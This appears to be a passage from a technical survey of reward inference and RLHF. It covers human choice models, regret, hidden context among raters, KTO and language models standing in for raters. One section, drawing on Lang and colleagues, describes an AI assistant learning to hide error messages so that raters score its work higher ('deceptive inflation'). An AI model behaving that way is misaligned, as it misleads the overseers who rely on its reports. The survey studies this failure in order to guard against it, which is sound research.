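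They also consider small disturbances in behaviour. If small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, as they do under noisy rationality, the learner isn't guaranteed to infer an accurate reward after even a tiny disturbance. With β = 1, someone who finds the grass 0.01 points worse than the pavement takes the pavement on 50.25% of walks, while someone who finds it 0.01 points better takes the pavement on 49.75%. Their preferences are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but it would take about 160,000 walks to tell them apart reliably. Any small unmodelled habit could lead the learner to confuse them.

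Confusing these two people would lose them at most 0.01 points per walk, and Skalse and Abate agree that such cases are not very worrying. But they show that ruling out small rewards does not solve the problem. Someone who loses 900 points by setting out and gains 1,000 by arriving has large rewards, but with γ = 0.9 they don't care whether they go.

A guarantee returns if the limits apply to the reward that remains after step 1 of the STARC calculation. If that remainder can't be tiny or enormous, noisily rational people with clearly different preferences always behave measurably differently, as long as the learner has the right discount factor and dynamics. For example, suppose the grass is always at least 1 point better or worse than the pavement. The person then takes the pavement on at most 27% of walks if the grass is better and at least 73% if it is worse, and a small disturbance can't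 turn one into the other.

### Three objections to the optimistic result

Skalse and Abate object to three parts of Hong and colleagues' analysis. The first is its use of the ordinary distance between rewards, which, as the STARC example shows, can be large when the difference is harmless and small when it is serious. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. In their experiments, though, the unknown was the position of a landing pad or the value of a goal relative to a fixed waypoint, and a distance between two positions is meaningful. They say they did not measure performance instead because, without knowing where a machine will use the reward, they can't rule out an environment that magnifies a small error.

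The second objection is that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function is usually false. Hong and colleagues set this issue aside as "orthogonal" to theirs, but the bus example shows that the two problems are connected. The error in the discount factor did so much harm only because shaping had already made very different rewards indistinguishable.

Skalse and Abate's third objection is that Hong and colleagues hardly examine strong log-concavity and don't establish whether it normally holds. For a single noisily rational choice, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the logarithm of each option's probability is concave in the weights. But it is flat in any direction where changing the weights doesn't affect behaviour, and shaping produces such directions. A model whose predictions don't change under shaping can therefore be strongly log-concave only if the designer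 limits the learner to a family of rewards that each predict different behaviour.

### Where the two sides disagree

That limit explains most of the apparent conflict. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error, however small, can be disastrous. If the learner knows that only arriving at the bus stop earns points, using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.89 changes its estimate from 10 to 9.89. If it also considers the possibility that setting out loses the person 891 points, it may get the person's wishes backwards.

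Hong and colleagues' guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Their limit on the divergence is

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) · |γ₁ − γ₂|

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. In a grid like theirs, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 points and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most log 5, or 1.6. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the formula that small errors in the discount factor do little harm.

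Skalse and Abate's results have the opposite weakness, because they describe the worst case. One pair of badly confused rewards is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the learner would almost never choose the wrong one. A learner with a sensible prior would not attribute a loss of 891 points to someone walking to a bus. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the analysis to likely rewards, but warn that the true reward has to be among them.

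Hong and colleagues expect better human models to lead to better inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate are less hopeful, concluding that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. Their theorems show only that behaviour and a nearly right human model can't guarantee this without reliable limits on what people might want.

Many real errors are also not small. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last. After six days, a learner that assumes rational choice with random noise assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to the person than the work it takes. When the person does finish, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability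 to the person not caring about the task. Only one reward was unknown here, so a model far from how the person behaved was enough to cause this failure, without any strange rewards.

### Newer bounds

In November 2026 Villin and colleagues published bounds that avoid two of the objections to Hong and colleagues' work. The bounds measure error by how much true reward a machine loses when it acts on the inferred reward, and they leave out the parts of the reward that behaviour can't reveal. If the person departs from the assumed model, for example because the learner has the wrong noise level, the extra loss is proportional to how far the person falls short of the model's optimum. This supports the optimistic side, but it too depends on a limited family of rewards (weighted sums of known features, with a cap on the weights), and it assumes the learner knows the dynamics exactly.

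*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) does allow for errors in the dynamics. Its learner can't observe the full state of the world, so it estimates the state with an imperfect model. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter. But this error is in the learner's estimate of the state, while Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the dynamics behind the person's choices.

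Other recent bounds assume that the human model is right and deal with errors in estimating people's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how errors in the estimated action probabilities lead to errors in the inferred reward. It adopts a convention that makes the reward unique, and requires the recorded behaviour to cover enough of the environment.

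A theorem in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) resembles Hong and colleagues'. It bounds the error in the reward by 1/μ times the error in the policy, where μ comes from a penalty that the designer adds to the learner's objective. However, the error is measured from the reward that minimises this penalty, which may not be what the person wants. The theorem therefore shows that the learner's answer is stable, but not that it is right.

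*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inference is highly brittle when the human model is wrong, including in continuous control. However, Hong and colleagues' tests in continuous control found no such brittleness. The paper proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are already known. The designer would need those known rewards, but no explicit human model.

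## To 2026: what comparisons are taken to mean in training language models

Many developers train language models on comparisons. A person, called a rater, reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies that raters picked, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its human model is the two-option version of noisy rationality:

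P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log P(rater picks the chosen reply over the rejected one)

The sum runs over all the comparisons, so the best fit is the reward function that makes the raters' choices most probable. If 88 out of 100 raters pick the same reply, its fitted reward is higher than the other reply's by log(88/12), or about 2 points. The formula leaves out β because the fitted reward already includes it as a factor.

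An 88 to 12 split among 100 raters could mean that each rater errs 12% of the time, that 12 of them want something different from the rest, or that 12 noticed a mistake the others missed. The fitted gap is 2 points in every case.

### Two-second clips in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could train neural networks on fairly complex tasks. Raters compared video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A clip's reward was the sum of the rewards of its steps. Raters could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

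The machine practised while raters compared clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, collected in under an hour, it taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any.

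The one change Christiano and colleagues made to the choice formula was to assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. Suppose one clip is 10 points better and the rater presses the wrong key. Under the plain formula, that answer has a probability of 1 in 22,000 and adds 10 to the loss, so the learner may distort its rewards to fit that answer. With the assumption of random error, the answer has a probability of 5% and adds only 3.

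### The role of comparisons in 2026

Comparisons are now one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits such checks with notable progress in reasoning. It argues that developers still need comparisons and other human judgements where no reliable check exists, as in customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions.

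People don't supply all the comparisons either. For general conversation, Kim, Cho and colleagues used about 16,000 synthetic pairs of replies from four language models. For mathematics, they used about 69,000 pairs in which a correct solution counts as preferred to an incorrect one.

The formula is still used despite these changes. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) uses it to fit a reward to people's comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, adjusts the language model directly without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about raters. When a checker supplies the label, as in the mathematics data, the formula no longer describes a person.

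### Judging decisions instead of points

A rater who watches two seconds of a game may think about what happens next. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which worked so well that the learner beat a program trained on the game's own score. But the choice formula doesn't allow for raters who think ahead, because it assumes that they add up only the reward inside the clip.

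Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Their measure is regret:

regret of a clip = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip. V(s) is the value of the best action available in state s, so a clip of perfect decisions has zero regret. The rest of the formula stays the same, except that lower regret takes the place of higher reward.

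Suppose a rater compares two one-step clips from the lawn, one where the person steps onto the pavement and one where they stand still at the corner. The person earns no points in either clip, so the usual formula predicts an even split. But standing still delays reaching the bus stop by a step, which gives it a regret of 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, while stepping onto the pavement has no regret. The regret model therefore predicts that 71% of raters will pick the step onto the pavement.

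The two models can also rank the same pair of clips differently. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual formula scores the first clip higher because that car has lost no points yet. When luck is involved, regret measures the quality of the decision rather than the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

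Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are best, whereas comparisons based on summed reward may not. Suppose a task deducts 1 point per step until the person reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it makes never reaching the goal the best plan. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every episode the same length, though their stated reason was that an early ending would reveal something about the task.

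The regret model also did better with real people. Fifty participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, knowing what each kind of road, coin and obstacle was worth in dollars. They then made 1,812 comparisons between short clips.

| Model | Average loss on new comparisons | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
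| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the exponential of minus the loss. The regret model fits better than the summed-reward model, but both leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. When the researchers used the comparisons to infer the reward, both models produced a near-optimal van driver with large samples, but the regret model needed fewer comparisons. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

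The regret model relies on the strong assumption that raters can recognise the best decision in each state. Knox and colleagues made the van task hard enough that participants often couldn't, so the result doesn't depend on perfect judges.

### Why the wrong formula often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why the summed-reward formula has trained so many useful systems, even if raters judge decisions. A learner that fits a reward to regret-based choices will learn the negative of each action's regret, which reinforcement learning researchers call its advantage. At the corner of the lawn, the advantage is 0 for the pavement, −2 for the forbidden grass and −0.9 for standing still.

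If these numbers are used as rewards in the original environment, a machine that maximises their total still takes the best action every time, because the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0 and all the others are negative. However, the numbers again fail to record the wish to catch a bus, so if the bus stop moves, the machine will still go to the old one.

Estimation errors can also cause trouble. If the learner's estimate for standing still is slightly above zero, a machine that doesn't discount the future can collect that reward forever by staying in the corner. Knox and colleagues found that the effect of these errors depends on the most rewarding loop in the environment. They recommend simply taking the action with the highest learned advantage.

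They apply the same reading to language models. Developers often treat each reply in a conversation as a separate choice, in effect assuming that it doesn't affect what follows. If the fitted score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's later effects, so developers don't need that assumption.

By 2026, researchers treat regret as a standard alternative to summed reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls them the two mainstream models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids simulating raters who compare short clips by summed reward, because real raters don't judge that way. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that partly accounts for what may happen after the clip but requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

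Researchers also disagree about how the rater imagines the machine will act after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues assume it will act perfectly. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) instead measures regret against the policy that produced the clip, because treating a weak policy's actions as the start of perfect behavior misinterprets them.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) model a rater's preferences as depending on how capable the rater thinks the machine is. In their example, a short road runs along a cliff and a longer one stays away from it. A rater who trusts the car to drive well will prefer a clip of the short road. If the car drives less well than the rater thinks, it may learn to take the short road and go over the cliff.

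They simulated this on a small grid with cliffs, using an agent that made some of its moves at random. When half its moves were random, the agent scored −7.36 on average if the simulated rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed perfect play. But when 10% were random, the accurate belief led to a lower score, 1.47 compared with 3.11 for a rater who assumed perfect play.

### When raters want different things

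Averaging over raters creates another problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data the reward model sees, such as who the rater is, their instructions or their mood. In the paper's model, a rater's utility for reply a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The rater always picks the reply with the higher utility, so what looks like noise comes from differences in z.

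They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, matters a great deal to a minority and slightly annoys everyone else. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point if a reply mentions the grants and 20% gain 10. Mentioning them is then worth 1.2 points on average. But users prefer the reply without the grants in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward scores that reply higher by log(80/20), or about 1.4 points.

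Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that it wins a comparison, averaged over all its possible opponents.

Suppose 100 neighbours compare routes for a delivery robot. Sixty rank the grass first, then the pavement, then a muddy track. The other 40 rank the pavement first, then the mud, then the grass.

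| Route | Wins against pavement | Wins against grass | Wins against mud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Grass | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Mud | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward ranks the pavement first, although most neighbours prefer the grass. If nobody had asked about the mud, it would have ranked the grass first. A developer can therefore change what the robot does by changing which questions raters answer, even if nobody's preferences change.

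The neighbours can also influence the result by lying. If the 60 who like the grass claim to prefer mud to the pavement, the pavement's average drops to 40% and the grass wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the system have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The fitted ranking does match the average utilities if hidden context affects every option in the same way, as independent random errors of equal size would. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because income matters much more to one reply than to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much the rater cares.

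### Learning a range of scores

Their proposed repair, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the choice formula becomes

P(rater picks A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. A wide curve suggests that raters disagree about the reply for reasons missing from the data. In another version, the learner divides the range into fixed scores and estimates the probability of each.

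Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some raters had picked the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless, and the combined data did not record which criterion each rater had used. They also collected replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

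| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

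The cautious versions judge a reply by the bottom 1% of its range of scores instead of the mean. A harmful but helpful reply has a wide range, so caution counts against it. Without caution, both repaired models preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. The improvement therefore comes from deciding how to treat disagreement, a choice the data don't determine. Caution is appropriate for the jailbreaks, but it could also suppress the Pell Grant reply, since raters disagree about that too.

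The method detected the mixture. The text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined (using the normal curve). The experiment tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on their scores.

### When raters see only part of the work

Raters who agree on what they want can also reward the wrong thing if they can't see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that ChatGPT users could rate replies without seeing the web pages the model had used, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed training on such feedback.

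In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater sees only part of the work, estimates from it how well the whole went, and chooses by the usual formula, with these estimates in place of the true rewards. A learner that assumes raters see everything treats the estimates as the true rewards. A machine trained on the resulting reward then learns to make its work look good to raters.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible error loses 5 points, a hidden one loses 6 because it is harder to fix, and not attempting the installation loses nothing. A silent log may mean that the assistant hid an error or that it never tried. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, they value a silent log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. The assistant therefore learns to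 hide its errors, although a hidden error is worse than a visible one. The rater would teach it not to only if they thought the probability that a silent log hid an error was above 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a machine raises its apparent score by making raters overestimate it more. They call the opposite problem overjustification, in which the machine gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, an assistant may print a long log that nobody wants to read because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had done no work.

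They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what the rater sees depends only on what happened and the best-looking behaviour is not the best. Apparent value equals true value plus the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. If a machine switches from the best behaviour to the best-looking one, its apparent value rises and its true value falls, so the average overestimate must have increased, the average underestimate must have decreased, or both.

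The obvious fix is to tell the learner what raters can see and what they assume about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software example where ordinary RLHF had failed. The assistant learned the best behaviour in three of them, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

Some differences still never affect the rater's choices. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The comparisons depend only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function can therefore greatly overvalue hiding errors and still fit the comparisons perfectly, as long as it undervalues the honest case enough to keep the average the same.

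When no such ambiguity exists, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But their repair uses a complete table of those beliefs, which would be very hard to write down for a real rater and a long task. They suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them, or letting raters question the machine about what it did.

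### Losses that count for more than gains

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues built a training method on this idea, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, not comparisons between replies.

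KTO scores a reply by how much more probable training has made it, on a logarithmic scale. It compares this score r with a reference point z, the average change across the model's replies. The value of a reply is then

λ_good · S(β(r − z)) if the label is good

λ_bad · S(β(z − r)) if the label is bad

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and training tries to make the total value as large as possible. The curve S flattens at both ends, so replies that are already far from the reference point have little further effect. The two weights, λ_good and λ_bad, allow losses to count for more than gains. If they are equal, the formula treats gains and losses symmetrically and contains no loss aversion.

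Kim, Cho and colleagues compared KTO with their own method, RePO, which applies the regret model to language models. They say that RePO consistently outperforms the existing methods, but their results show a closer contest with KTO. With a model of 4 billion parameters, KTO scored 63.9% on the conversation test Arena-Hard, against 60.1% for RePO and 44.5% for DPO. RePO won more often on another test, AlpacaEval 2. On the mathematics test MATH, KTO got 67.4%, RePO 65.5% and DPO 56.7%. (Another of the paper's tables gives DPO 63.7% on the same test, so the gap may be much smaller.)

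Both methods clearly beat DPO in conversation, but this is weak evidence that they describe raters better. The comparisons were synthetic, and in mathematics the labels recorded only whether an answer was correct. A method can't gain from an accurate model of loss aversion or regret when nobody felt either. Their advantage on those tests presumably comes from how they adjust the language model. Testing whether modelling loss aversion improves what a learner infers about people would require real raters whose wishes the experimenters know.

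### Changing the raters to fit the formula

Developers could try to change how raters answer instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, trained them to follow one of the two models, or reworded the question. All three approaches moved people's answers towards the intended model. The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their wishes without changing the wishes themselves.

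Showing raters the regret of each clip requires already knowing the reward, so it can't help discover an unknown reward. Training raters on a known task and rewording the question are more practical.

Dandekar and colleagues tried to change what raters believe about the machine. They recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated car. Some first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. In each of 15 pairs, both clips showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

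After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, each of the three groups had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Still, a single video changed what people said they preferred, although all three groups compared the same kind of clips.

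Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the machine does before asking them for comparisons. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate raters by hiding the machine's failures, and suggest choosing representative examples to prevent this.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, direct raters' attention instead. In their example, someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and keeps it away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot works out which features the demonstrations neglected, asks the person to concentrate on those, and shows two movements that differ in them. The choice formula then has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

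P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · w_i · φ_i)

Here φ_i is the amount of feature i in the movement, w_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention they pay to it. The robot sets β_i to zero for every feature it has told the person to ignore.

In simulations, focusing questions on neglected features improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the choice of questions and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. But setting β_i to zero assumes that people follow the instructions completely. If a user who was asked to think only about the distance to people also objects to a movement that nearly spills the coffee, the robot will wrongly treat the objection as being about distance.

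### Language models in place of raters

Developers also use language models in place of people, as raters or simulated users. Because language models learn from so much human writing, they might capture biases that nobody has written into a formula. But *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu et al., 2024) found that when GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other leading models of the time predicted people's choices between gambles, the predictions followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices did.

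The same models interpreted people's choices much as human observers do, because both expect people to be rational. A language model may therefore be good at predicting how people explain each other's choices but poor at predicting what they will do. Using one as a simulated rater would lead a learner to assume too high a β, which is more harmful than assuming one that is too low.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake when trying to give useful information, be kind, or both. The researchers had results from people in the same situations, and a psychological model that estimates how much weight a speaker gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

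People who wanted both tended to use indirect phrases such as "not amazing". When the researchers gave the language models a goal, the models changed their weights in the expected direction, but by more than people did. A model told to be kind put more weight on kindness than a person with the same instruction. This is a different error from overestimating how rationally people gamble, but it too would make simulated people more consistent than real ones. The study used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, so its numbers may no longer apply.

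### Whether there is a fixed reward to find

All these repairs assume that raters have a reward function and that the difficulty is in how they express it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that people construct preferences from their values and that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a kind reply and a frank one may have no preference until asked, and may then choose differently on different days. Dandekar and colleagues cite similar work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on how people can form a preference while an experimenter is asking about it.

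On this view, if a reward model scores the kind reply 0.3 points higher than the frank one, the difference doesn't measure anything real. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

Lang and colleagues' paper suggests a partial reply. They assume one rater with a fixed reward function because a company may tell its raters to follow a written policy or constitution. The reward function then represents that document rather than the raters' own tastes. This concedes much of the objection, since the comparisons show how raters apply the document but not whether its standards are right. If the document lists both kindness and frankness as values without ranking them, each rater still has to decide which matters more.

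Another reply is to let the reward vary. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, the hidden context can include the rater's mood or the wording of the question, so the same person can have different utilities on different days. This model describes the changing answers, but the developer must still decide which mood or wording should count.

The two views make different predictions. Suppose raters split evenly between a kind reply and a frank one, and someone then makes the frank reply slightly clearer. More than half of raters should now prefer the frank reply if the two were tied on a single scale, but the split may not change if their values have no common scale. Under noisy rationality, an improvement of 0.1 points would raise the frank reply's share from 50% to 52.5%, so distinguishing the two predictions with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 comparisons.
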